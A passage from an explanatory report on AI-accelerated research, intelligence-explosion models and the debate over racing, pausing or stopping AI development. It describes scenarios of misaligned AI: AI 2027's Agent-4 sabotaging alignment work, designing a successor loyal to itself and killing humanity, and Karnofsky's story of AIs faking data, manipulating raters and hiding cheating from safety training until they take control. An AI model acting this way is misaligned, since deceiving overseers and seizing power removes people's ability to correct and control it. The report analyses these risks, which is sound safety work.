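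Several things could make the estimate too high. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, so other abilities may have improved less, and the period METR used for comparison may have been unusually slow. The estimate also depends on unreleased models, and an earlier version without the newest of them gave 1.7 instead of 1.9. But these figures are changing quickly. Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 only six weeks before METR's report, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected just 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

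Anthropic's employees reported much larger benefits, estimating in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them about twelve times as productive. METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence, because employees had answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a company by the same amount. METR had also given little weight to a staff survey when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. In that review, METR (2026) found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

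Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's findings, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much.

In September, OpenAI counted 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every eight hours of human work. In June, agents had still been doing less work than people. The agents worked at every stage of research, but rarely on high-level planning. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that the figure later reached 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once. Even so, staff credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2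 Astra. One researcher said that an agent had suggested important ideas, and another doubted that people would stay better than agents for long at choosing which ideas to pursue.

OpenAI's capability score has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. That is only about 17 percent faster, although agents now work several times as many hours as the researchers. Agent-hours are a poor measure of labour, because an hour spent on a bad idea or on watching a training run counts as much as an hour that leads to a discovery.

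### Fitting the measurements to the model

In the standard model, multiplying research labour by some amount multiplies progress by that amount to the power λ. Someone who knew how much AI had multiplied labour at Anthropic could therefore estimate λ from METR's result. If AI made progress 1.7 times as fast by multiplying labour twelvefold, as the staff polls suggest, λ would be only about 0.2, and the loop would fade unless β was even smaller. If AI had multiplied labour fourfold, λ would be about 0.4, and if it had doubled labour, about 0.8. The staff's highest estimates of added labour are therefore the least favourable to an intelligence explosion, since they imply that a large increase in labour produced little extra progress. A shortage of chips would have the same effect, and one year's data from one company can't separate the two explanations.

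The other parameter, β, requires a longer record because it describes how the effort needed for each improvement changes as software gets better. The training contest could provide that record for small models if METR estimated the effort behind the early steps as carefully as the later ones. At Anthropic, METR saw no evidence of important bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months, but it said it was not confident in this conclusion and that its understanding of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so other researchers cannot use it to estimate β or settle the dispute about chips.

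METR's report gives some evidence about generation time, which runs from when one model starts to contribute until a successor that benefited from its work is ready to do the same. The report lists three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training in July, August to September, and September to October, so new models were evidently arriving every month or two. But their development probably overlapped, so a generation could take much longer than the gap between two models.

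Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, found that if the acceleration compounded, a naive extrapolation led to superintelligence within a year. Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, provided AI plausibly explains the change. Cotra judged that Anthropic had already reached this threshold. The extrapolation also assumes that each gain will keep producing enough extra research to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas and any shortage of chips. A one-time doubling of speed is consistent with that assumption, but also with gains that soon shrink.

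Ord showed that accelerating growth would not be conclusive either. If a measure of AI grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, it would appear to be heading for infinity under the standard model, yet it would remain finite at every date if the same pattern continued. Measurements over a limited period can make an explosion seem more or less likely, but they can't confirm or exclude one, because the outcome depends on returns at levels of ability that nobody has reached. Ord suggested requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning, so that outsiders could at least see whether these times were getting shorter.

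## Whether to race, slow down or stop, 2022–2026

Developers will probably have to decide whether to continue before anyone knows if an intelligence explosion has begun. The outcome of *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of automated research, depends on such a decision. In the autumn of 2027, a model called Agent-4 does most of the research at the leading company, the fictional OpenBrain. Safety staff find circumstantial evidence that Agent-4 is sabotaging their alignment work, but a Chinese rival is only about two months behind. A committee of executives and officials must choose between continuing with Agent-4 and slowing down to investigate.

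The scenario has two endings. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Staff retrain Agent-4 until the warning signs disappear, but it designs a successor that serves Agent-4's aims. The AI later builds an economy of robots and kills everyone with a bioweapon. In the other ending, the committee slows down, outside researchers join the safety work, and OpenBrain switches to models whose written reasoning people can follow. The company shuts down Agent-4 and eventually builds a superintelligence that obeys the committee.

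The AI Futures Project meant AI 2027 as a forecast, not a recommendation. The scenario also isn't evidence that slowing down is right, because it assumes that Agent-4 is misaligned, which the committee doesn't know. Suppose the committee believes that slowing down to investigate would let it find and fix any fault, but would give the rival a 30 percent chance of overtaking. If the rival's system would then have a 60 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, slowing down carries an 18 percent risk of one. Continuing is safer only if Agent-4 is less likely than that to cause a catastrophe.

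If the rival were closer and had an 80 percent chance of overtaking, the threshold would rise to 48 percent. The same evidence about Agent-4 could therefore justify opposite decisions, depending on how close the rival is. Real leads may be short. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario based on the state of the industry at the start of that year, two competitors are only a month behind OpenBrain.

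### The case for racing

If advanced AI is coming whatever one developer does, a careless developer may take the place of a careful one that withdraws. A careful developer that stays in front can set an example, study the most capable systems and perhaps use its lead to work on safety. Anthropic has defended its work on frontier models in roughly this way.

Between countries, the argument is more about power. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls it the dominance doctrine. On this view, once AI does most AI research, a country with a small lead will improve its AI faster than its rivals and the gap will widen. It could then use its systems to develop missile defences, drone swarms and cyberattacks that leave its rivals unable to retaliate. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in the paper, thought a lead of only months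 could be decisive.

People who hold this view do not necessarily want a war. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, describes Dario Amodei's plan for a coalition of democracies. The coalition would secure its chip supply, keep chips from its adversaries and gain military superiority, then share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. Aschenbrenner similarly wanted to offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. On this view, an agreement comes after the race because the losing side has no reason to sign one earlier.

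Racing might also help safety research. Methods that work on weak systems may fail on strong ones, so researchers learn most from studying the strongest systems available. Those systems could also do some of the research. If this is right, slowing AI development would slow alignment research too.

People who favour racing think advocates of restraint misjudge who will listen to them. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, summarised the blogger Scott Alexander's version of this objection, which is that a campaign led by the AI safety community would mostly slow the United States, and within it the friendliest and most careful companies, so the reckless ones would build advanced AI first.

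The argument depends on the leader being more careful than its rivals and staying so under pressure. Every developer can believe this about itself, but they can't all be right. The argument also depends on the leader keeping control of its AI, because a country gains nothing by winning the race if it loses control of the winning system.

### Grace's case for slowing down

Grace thought that people worried about AI had been too quick to dismiss slowing it down. As she told it, they had spent a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, knowing this was extremely ambitious. When that proved too hard, they considered it delusional to ask people not to build a dangerous one. She objected that they accepted extreme ambition in design but not in efforts to slow AI. She had no firm view on whether any particular effort would be worthwhile, but thought the first guess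 should be "probably".

Her first argument was that restraint is common. US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries hardly pursue human cloning, even though they have no explicit agreement not to. Economic pressure can also be surprisingly weak. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though infections were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year.

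Grace also argued that coordination doesn't require a world government. She pointed out that almost everyone avoids eating sand without a treaty, because hardly anyone would gain from eating it. If developers believed that a certain kind of AI would probably kill them, they would have as little reason to build it. Even without that belief, researchers could decline dangerous projects, funders could move money to safer ones, and laboratories could agree in advance which results would make them pause. She thought people too often treated any economic incentive as irresistible and any temporary delay as worthless.

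These examples show that restraint is possible, but they are easier cases than AI. A country that bans cloning doesn't expect a rival that allows it to defeat it within two years. The comparison with sand applies only to dangers that developers believe in. In *AI 2027*, the committee votes to continue because six of its ten members are not convinced of the danger.

### Whether racing is in anyone's interest

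A country might accept all this and still race out of self-interest. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) tried to show that even this is a mistake. They used payoffs in which only the order of the numbers matters, starting with those a supporter of racing might assign and then changing them in two steps.

| Outcome for a country | Racing view | With the risks of a race added | With doubts about a decisive lead |
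|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Neither side races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both sides race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first column is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lowered the value of a mutual race because racing makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. Besides losing control of AI, countries might start a preventive war, misuse a system that obeys them, suffer a series of disruptions their institutions can't absorb, or gradually hand over power to machines. Alignment research addresses only the loss of control to a misaligned system. Preventing the other catastrophes takes laws, negotiations and public debate, which are hard to speed up.

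A race would also waste much of the safety research that is supposed to make it acceptable. A test that finds a dangerous model is of little use if competition keeps the company from stopping. And if a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it.

They then lowered their estimate of the value of racing alone because a decisive strategic advantage may require a very large lead. AI companies cannot yet stop a determined state from stealing their models' weights, and a country that feared domination could sabotage the leader's data centres. A rapid intelligence explosion might create a large enough lead, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control.

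Even so, racing is never the worse choice in the last column. If the rival holds back, racing and holding back are both worth 3. If the rival races, racing is worth 1 and holding back is worth 0. The case against racing therefore depends on a claim that is not in the table, that a country's decision to race makes its rival more likely to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that China was not yet racing to AGI, so Americans who assumed that it was might create the race they feared. They took no position on what to do if a rival was certain to race regardless.

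Carlsmith gave an example in which restraint is better if the other side also holds back. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if your rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. If your rival is rushing, you should probably rush too, since your winning would be safer and you would prefer the outcome. But if your rival is going slowly, rushing raises the risk of extinction from 10 to 50 percent. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Each side wants to do what the other does, so trust matters more than in a prisoner's dilemma.

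The result still depends on how bad a rival's victory would be. Suppose your own victory is worth 1, extinction is worth 0, and mutual restraint leads to a world order halfway between what the two sides want. If a rival's victory is worth 0.5 to you, mutual restraint is worth 0.9 × 0.75, or about 0.68, compared with 0.5 for rushing alone. If a rival's victory is as bad as extinction, mutual restraint is worth only 0.45, and rushing is better whatever the rival does. Mutual restraint and rushing alone are equal when a rival's victory is worth about 0.11. A government can therefore greatly fear a rival's victory and still have good reason to hold back, as long as it thinks extinction would be clearly worse.

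### What restraint would take

Carlsmith argued for capability restraint, or choosing not to build or deploy more capable AI until it can be done safely, because making AI safe takes time. He thought people who oppose restraint in every situation are in effect saying that if survival requires restraint, "our plan is to die". He wanted governments and companies to be able to slow down when the evidence justified it, and he was unusually frank about the drawbacks.

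A single company can restrain itself without anyone else's agreement, either by using its lead to do safety work or by leaving the race and perhaps publishing safety research for others to use. But a lead may not last long. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical model of AI pauses, assumes that a rival six months behind would need twelve months to catch up with a leader that stopped. Under that assumption, the leader could pause for about a year before the rival overtook it.

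Governments could require all companies in a country to slow down together. Carlsmith was fairly optimistic about this, because aviation regulators already certify aircraft without building any, and a company that might kill everyone should have to make a safety case at least as detailed as an airline's. He was less optimistic about agreements between rival countries.

The best reason to think such an agreement could work is that leading AI systems need huge numbers of specialised chips, which come from a few companies and run in data centres that are hard to conceal. Inspectors could monitor both the chips and the data centres. Better algorithms are much harder to monitor, and they reduce the number of chips a secret project needs. Carlsmith cited an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a project with a tenth of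 the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. Algorithms might improve more slowly during a pause, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, or faster if AI did the research.

The agreement would also need a way to let development resume. A national regulator can examine a company's secret methods and approve its next model without telling competitors. An international body would have staff from rival countries, and each government would suspect the others' staff of passing on what they saw. Leaked secrets would help hidden projects and shorten the pause. Sharing everything openly would avoid this suspicion, but the country with the best algorithms would have to give up its lead.

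Carlsmith worried most that restraint could concentrate power. Countries might merge their projects into one, or a single country might become strong enough to impose a pause on everyone else. Verifying that nobody was doing forbidden research could require frightening levels of surveillance. Democracies might also lose ground to authoritarian states that cheated or caught up.

He concluded that a large coalition could probably prevent anyone from building world-ending AI for at least a few years, and that these would be the most valuable years for safety research. This judgement is reasonable if current methods continue to need vast computing power. It would be wrong if somebody found a way to build dangerous AI on ordinary computers, and a pause gives everyone more time to look for one.

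### The case for stopping

Yudkowsky and Soares think a pause of a few years would not be enough. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them, can't choose the aims that result, and will have no second attempt once a system is strong enough to defeat humanity. In their view, the disaster would happen no matter who built the system, so it would not help for careful developers to lead the race. They also think that supporters of a short pause wrongly assume a method for choosing an AI's aims is nearly ready, when nobody has one.

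The book proposes a worldwide ban on developing more advanced AI. An international authority would monitor large collections of chips. The ban would also cover research into more efficient algorithms, which would gradually make the limits on chips useless. Yudkowsky and Soares answer those who call such an effort impossible by pointing to the Second World War, in which the Allies mobilised at least 60 million people. They still want people to build superintelligence eventually, and hope to use the time during the ban to enhance human intelligence, so that people more capable than today's best researchers can solve alignment.

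In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, issued a public statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and public figures from the political left and right. People can sign the statement without agreeing on how likely extinction is, but it leaves out how anyone would enforce the prohibition or decide that scientists had reached a consensus.

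Carlsmith had two objections to an indefinite stop. Enhancing human intelligence would probably take more than a decade, and he doubted that a ban would last that long. He also thought it wrong to demand near-certainty before resuming, since other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, continue during a pause.

His second objection is weaker than it may seem, because those dangers may add only about 0.1 percentage points of risk a year, and even slow safety research could easily offset that while the risk from AI is high. The first is more serious, because if the ban collapsed after five years with no progress on aligning actual AI systems, the race would resume with better chips and much the same danger. Carlsmith therefore rejected the idea that people worried about AI should give up technical safety work and campaign only for a ban. Anyone sure that alignment is hopeless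 without enhanced researchers would disagree, and neither side can prove how hard alignment is.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a different kind of restraint in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), one that did not require states to trust one another. If one country tried to gain a decisive lead by building superintelligence, its rivals could sabotage the project secretly, attack its computers openly or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. They expected fear of these attacks to deter every country from trying. They called the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

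This avoids a weakness in the other positions, which assume more about how rivals will behave. Advocates of racing expect rivals to accept defeat, and advocates of a treaty need them to keep their promises, whereas Hendrycks and his co-authors assumed only that states want to survive. Carlsmith thought it an advantage that such a system could arise from existing rivalries without anyone setting it up from above.

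A country can't threaten a dangerous project it hasn't detected. Satellites can photograph a data centre but can't show what model its computers are training or whether someone has found a better algorithm. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum pointed out that algorithms and hardware would keep improving while the threats held back the largest projects. Over time, a country could do the same work with fewer chips spread across many places, so they expected deterrence to delay superintelligence rather than prevent it permanently.

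A government could also start a war by firing missiles at a rival's data centre that it wrongly believed was training a superintelligence. This becomes more likely if defences against hacking and sabotage improve, perhaps with the help of AI, because missiles would then be the only threat left. The deterrent also works only if both sides understand it. A country that considers superintelligence harmless won't expect anyone to risk war over it.

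Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could not say whether deterrence or an open race would be more likely to lead to nuclear war. Deterrence may work better as a backup for an agreement than as a substitute for one. Carlsmith suggested that countries could build their approved data centres where others could destroy them, so that a country that expelled the inspectors would risk losing its data centres. In *AI 2027*, a threat of this kind might hold back the Chinese company while OpenBrain investigated Agent-4, but China could make the same threat against OpenBrain.

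### Bostrom's best time to build superintelligence

In most of these arguments, the only risk of delay is what rivals might do. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, objected that about 170,000 people die every day and that superintelligence might save most of them. He compared building it to risky surgery for a fatal disease, where a patient may sensibly wait for a better surgeon but can't wait forever.

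The model counts only the interests of people alive now. Bostrom assumed that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and keep their yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching immediately and never, launching gives a longer expected life if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where *x* is the chance that AI kills everyone. This is true for any risk below about 97 percent.

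That figure is much less important than it sounds, because nobody has to choose between now and never. Bostrom therefore let the risk fall over time as safety research progresses. If *p* is the initial risk, *r* the rate at which it declines, *m*₀ the yearly rate of death before superintelligence and *m*₁ the rate afterwards, the best time to launch is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

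or immediately, if this is negative. He set *m*₀ at 1/40 and *m*₁ at 1/1,400. The table gives the best delay for several levels of initial risk.

| Yearly fall in the risk | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | none | none | none |
| 1% | none | none | none | 31 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
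| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

Bostrom's table has 14.3 years where this one has 31. His figure is apparently a slip, since his formula gives 31.4. The longest delays come when safety improves fairly slowly. If it improves very fast, the work is soon done, and if it hardly improves, people die during the wait for little gain in safety.

The formula also implies that, if any wait is worthwhile, the initial risk affects how long to wait but not how much risk to accept at launch. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is when it reaches about 19 percent, whether it started at 50 or 95 percent. Waiting another year would then reduce the risk by about two percentage points, but about two percent of the people who might have benefited would die in the meantime.

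Bostrom added that people who care less about the distant future should usually wait longer, because centuries of extra life are worth less to them. He counted a much better quality of life after superintelligence as a reason to launch sooner. He said the same of giving priority to the worst off, since people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. These refinements did not usually lead to very long delays unless the initial risk was high and safety research was slow.

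### What the model leaves out

The result depends heavily on how much is lost each year by waiting. Bostrom's rate of 2.5 percent a year comes from spreading deaths evenly over an average of 40 remaining years, but most people alive today will die many years from now. Carlsmith noted that about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die annually, or 0.75 percent. He also considered civilisation as a whole, for which waiting carries the risk of some other catastrophe, perhaps 0.1 percent a year. The table applies Bostrom's formula to each rate, starting from a 50 percent risk that falls by a tenth every year. The last row assumes that superintelligence would end all other risks to civilisation.

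| Yearly cost of waiting | Risk at the best time to launch | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (Bostrom) | 19% | 9 years |
| 0.75% (deaths today) | 6% | 20 years |
| 0.1% (other catastrophes) | 0.9% | 38 years |

The 20-year figure is somewhat too long because today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages. Still, the choice of whose interests to count matters far more than most of the refinements. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) had already considered the question for humanity as a whole and concluded that delay tends to reduce total risk if AI is more dangerous than all other threats combined. McAleese added that future advances in synthetic biology and nanotechnology could make waiting more dangerous.

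Carlsmith called leaving out future generations a glaring moral omission. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom called the acceleration he thought Bostrom was defending abhorrent. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic argued that the conclusion followed almost trivially from counting only people alive now, and that those people care whether humanity survives. Bostrom replied that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on distant generations, and that philosophers often work out what follows from a moral view without endorsing it. His reply is a fair defence of the exercise, but the paper makes its comparison with surgery without the condition that only people alive now count, and readers could easily take it as advice for everyone.

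Another objection is that the model presents a false choice between superintelligence and no progress. People could use more limited AI to develop medicines, improve their institutions and give better advice, without building a general system that acts on its own. Better judgement would also make a later attempt to build superintelligence less likely to go wrong. Bostrom's own calculations partly support this objection. In one version with an initial risk of 50 percent, the best pause is 1.3 years, but it rises to 6.3 years if other advances have already reduced death rates to the level he expects from superintelligence. He doubted that such advances would come quickly, because treatments need long trials. The same doubt applies to treatments developed by superintelligence, unless it could do without the trials.

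Bostrom advised moving quickly toward AGI, then pausing briefly before deploying it fully. He expected safety research to progress fastest once researchers could study the actual system. In his main example, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first few months, 25 percent for the next year and 5 percent for five years after that. The best pause is therefore often a few months to a little over a year. If tests can reveal how dangerous the system is, he thought developers should launch sooner if it keeps passing and later if it fails, rather than fix a date in advance.

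*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), another mathematical model, favours an early pause. It assumes that computing power keeps growing while a laboratory waits, so the laboratory moves through later stages faster when it resumes. A 12-month pause at the start adds 0.03 to its accumulated exposure to danger during the wait but reduces later exposure by 0.20. A pause that begins after about month 13 increases the total risk, because the laboratory spends the year with a more dangerous AI model. The benefit of pausing early could also disappear if rushing to catch up is especially dangerous. The disagreement with Bostrom depends on how much researchers would learn from studying a nearly finished AGI. A late pause could be worth the extra exposure if they learned a great deal, but otherwise they would be keeping a dangerous system for a year with little benefit.

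Bostrom listed many ways a pause could go wrong. Governments might exempt military projects, work might move to less careful countries, or a temporary ban might become permanent. He preferred a pause in which the leading developer gives up part of its lead, because this needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. He acknowledged that current leads are at most a few months. His advice to hurry and then pause therefore requires a lead that few developers have, and hurrying may lead rivals to speed up too, which would shorten that lead.

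### What governments and companies have agreed

Governments have mostly agreed that the danger deserves attention. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union recognised that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm. They promised to cooperate on understanding the risks but set no limits. A year later, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. This addresses one danger of military AI but does not slow its development. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries signed a statement on open and inclusive AI, but the United States and Britain refused.

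At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised to define which risks would be intolerable and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. This commits them to capability restraint, but each company sets its own threshold and judges whether its models have crossed it. In 2025 several also signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits them to assessing dangers such as loss of control, though Meta declined to sign.

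By December 2026 no treaty limited how capable an AI system could be or required rival countries to pause together. Amodei had called for a voluntary global slowdown, which some companies supported and the US president opposed. If OpenBrain's committee met under these arrangements, it could ask the company to honour its own safety threshold, but six members could argue in good faith from ambiguous evidence that Agent-4 had not crossed it. The other four would have no agreement with China to offer as an alternative and no inspectors to check whether the Chinese company had stopped.

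## Why judgement may fall behind capability, 2023–2026

The committee in *AI 2027* had the power to stop Agent-4 but could not tell whether it should. Better AI may help less with decisions like this than it does with research. The argument for expecting such a lag has five steps:

1. AI improves fastest at tasks whose results a person or computer can check quickly.
2. Programming and mathematics are mostly tasks of this kind, while strategy and philosophy mostly are not.
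3. AI systems will therefore learn to build powerful technology before they learn to judge how people should use it.
4. People's own judgement will also improve slowly, because they get just as little feedback.
5. Whoever is in charge will therefore gain power faster than wisdom, and their mistakes will do more damage.

The first two steps follow from how developers train AI, since reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt. To be reasonably sure whether an adviser's plans succeed 60 percent of the time or half the time, a company needs the results of about 190 plans. A company that makes two major strategic decisions a year would take 95 years to reach that number, while a coding agent can attempt 190 small repairs in an afternoon and a computer can check them all.

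Philosophical questions provide even less feedback. A developer that wrongly decided that AI systems cannot suffer could act on the mistake for centuries without failing a test. Developers can ask people to score answers to such questions, but raters who can't tell a good argument from one that merely sounds impressive will reward both, and the model will learn whichever is easier to produce.

The third step is the least certain, because skills can carry over from one kind of task to another. Models are also trained on a great deal of history, and forecasting next month's events gives them some practice at judging an uncertain world. A lag is plausible but not inevitable. Forethought discussed whether it is inevitable in an interview with Wei Dai, who had earlier criticised AI companies for neglecting philosophy. They also discussed "illegible problems", crucial issues that almost nobody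 has noticed. These are especially awkward for a company that releases a model once it has fixed every known fault, because fixing those faults brings the release closer without addressing the unnoticed problems.

### How ordinary incentives could lead to catastrophe

In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, a story on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky (2023) imagined companies that test their systems, fix the faults they find and still lose control. He was then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, which funds research on AI safety.

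In the story, companies first use AI for customer service. The systems give false information, insult customers and help with illegal requests, so the companies penalise this behaviour in training until it becomes rare. Some people conclude that market pressure is enough to make AI safe, since nobody will buy an unsafe product.

Later, AI systems are about as useful to research teams as top scientists, and they do much more to improve AI than to make it safe. Some of them fake data to make a new algorithm look better, steal money when told to earn it, or manipulate the people who score them. The companies respond as they did before, and the number of known incidents falls again.

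Training can penalise only the misconduct that trainers catch. Suppose a model cheats on 100 of every 1,000 tasks and its trainers catch 80 of these cases. If training removes every kind of cheating they can catch, the recorded number falls to zero, but the model still cheats on 20 of every 1,000 tasks, in the ways that were hardest to detect. The developers in Bostrom's scenario also misread a falling accident rate, but Karnofsky explained how safety training itself could produce one.

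Two characters then argue about whether to build a model ten times as large. The first points to a chart of falling incidents. The second answers that the models may have become better at avoiding detection, and that the company should have to show the risk is low before it goes on. The first rejects every precaution the second suggests, arguing that a less careful company will go ahead if this one pauses, and that other countries will catch up if the government regulates all the companies. The first also objects that better security and more safety research would take time and staff that the company needs to stay ahead.

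None of these answers is stupid, and a well-meaning executive could give all of them, but together they mean that no evidence could ever make the company slow down. In the story, stronger warnings follow, but experts disagree about what they mean. By the time researchers have diagnosed one incident, a much better system has replaced the one behind it. AI eventually runs companies and then countries.

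Karnofsky gave names to four reasons why good test results might mislead a developer.

| Problem | What a good test result can't settle |
|---|---|
| Lance Armstrong | Whether the system stopped cheating or learned to hide it, as the cyclist hid his doping |
| King Lear | Whether the system will behave as well once people have handed power to it |
| Lab mice | Whether findings about weaker systems apply to systems with human-like abilities |
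| First contact | Whether anything learned so far applies to systems far beyond human ability |

A commenter on *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* pointed out that good engineering could prevent some of the story's incidents. If an AI system proposes a new algorithm, an ordinary program can run it on test cases and report the real results, so the system can't fake them. Companies should take this precaution wherever they can, but it works only for tasks whose results are easy to check, and no program can test a ten-year research strategy this way.

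Karnofsky admitted that his case for worrying about misaligned AI was far from conclusive, since training by reward might work as intended. Even then, developers could cause a catastrophe by selling obedient systems to people who wanted to design weapons, or by letting an authoritarian government steal one. He hoped for safety standards that apply to all companies, so that no company would fall behind by being careful. He also wanted researchers to find safety measures cheap enough that companies would have little reason to refuse them. The cautious character in his story loses the argument partly because everything she can offer is expensive and unproven.

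### A century of change in ten years

Karnofsky focused mainly on AI companies. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought extended the argument to governments and other institutions in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They argued that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

To illustrate this, they imagined the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. Scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926, and the first atomic bomb test follows about 200 days later. People walk on the Moon in 1929. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that they would probably have chosen a much riskier course if forced to decide within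 a day.

The danger comes from technology speeding up while human thinking does not. If everything happened ten times as fast, including thought, nothing important would change. MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the mismatch to living through the past century at its normal pace but being awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Institutions have fixed schedules as well. The US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the first Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it must give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. At ten times the usual rate of progress, ten months' worth of new technology would arrive during a one-month delay.

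Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute the premise that judgement may fall behind capability, since they expect slow institutions to hold back the technology. But people who develop a cyberweapon, a propaganda campaign or a better method of training AI can use it without waiting for anyone's permission.

### Which problems can wait for superintelligence

There is an obvious reply to a long list of future problems, which is to align superintelligence first and then let it solve the rest. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought this right for some problems and wrong for others. Their test amounts to three questions:

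1. Will the problem arrive before aligned superintelligence does?
2. Will the chance to solve it disappear before then?
3. Would work today change how soon superintelligent help arrives, how good it is, or who can use it?

If the answer to all three is no, people can leave the problem for later. A chance can disappear because early decisions set precedents, because a solution takes years to put in place, or because people learn who stands to win. The table applies the test to a few examples.

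| Problem | Can it wait? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An unsolved question about the age of the universe | Yes | The question will be just as open later |
| Engineered diseases that weaker AI could help create | No | The danger comes first |
| An agreement to share power after AGI | No | The eventual winner will have less reason to sign |
| Rules that keep officials from using advanced AI | No | Officials could not use the help when it arrived |
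| Property rights in space | Probably not | The first claims may set a precedent |

Sharing power is an especially important example. Before anyone knows which country will lead, each has reason to agree to share power in case it loses. A leader already far ahead would be giving something up, and its rivals would have little to offer in return.

The test is useful, but applying it takes some of the judgement that may be scarce. Whoever applies it has to guess which dangers will arrive before superintelligence and whether the superintelligence will be aligned. If it isn't, none of the problems left for later will get solved. Many problems are also urgent by this test, and it does not rank them. MacAskill and Moorhouse put AI tools for advice, negotiation and collective decision-making among the first things to build, because these would help with several problems at once.

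### Safety progress, risk evaluation and restraint

"Better judgement" is too vague to guide much work. Carlsmith's essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* is more precise. He defines a developer's capability frontier as the most powerful system the developer has built or deployed, and its safety range as the systems it could build or deploy safely. To avoid disaster, the developer has to keep the frontier inside the range.

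Three things make this possible. Safety progress extends the range. Risk evaluation shows the developer how dangerous its next step would be. Capability restraint keeps the developer from taking steps outside the range.

Carlsmith compares AI development to exploring a dark cave where some surfaces are covered in slime that releases poison gas when touched. A heat lamp can melt the slime safely, but the explorers have only a weak flashlight for finding it. The lamp represents safety progress, the flashlight represents risk evaluation, and the ability to stand still until the way is clear represents restraint.

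Suppose that, on some scale of capability, a company's methods are good enough for systems up to level 50 and its next model will reach level 55. If the company knows this, it can improve its methods or cancel the model. If it wrongly believes that its methods work up to level 60, it will build the model in good faith. Caution and good intentions would not prevent this mistaken strategy.

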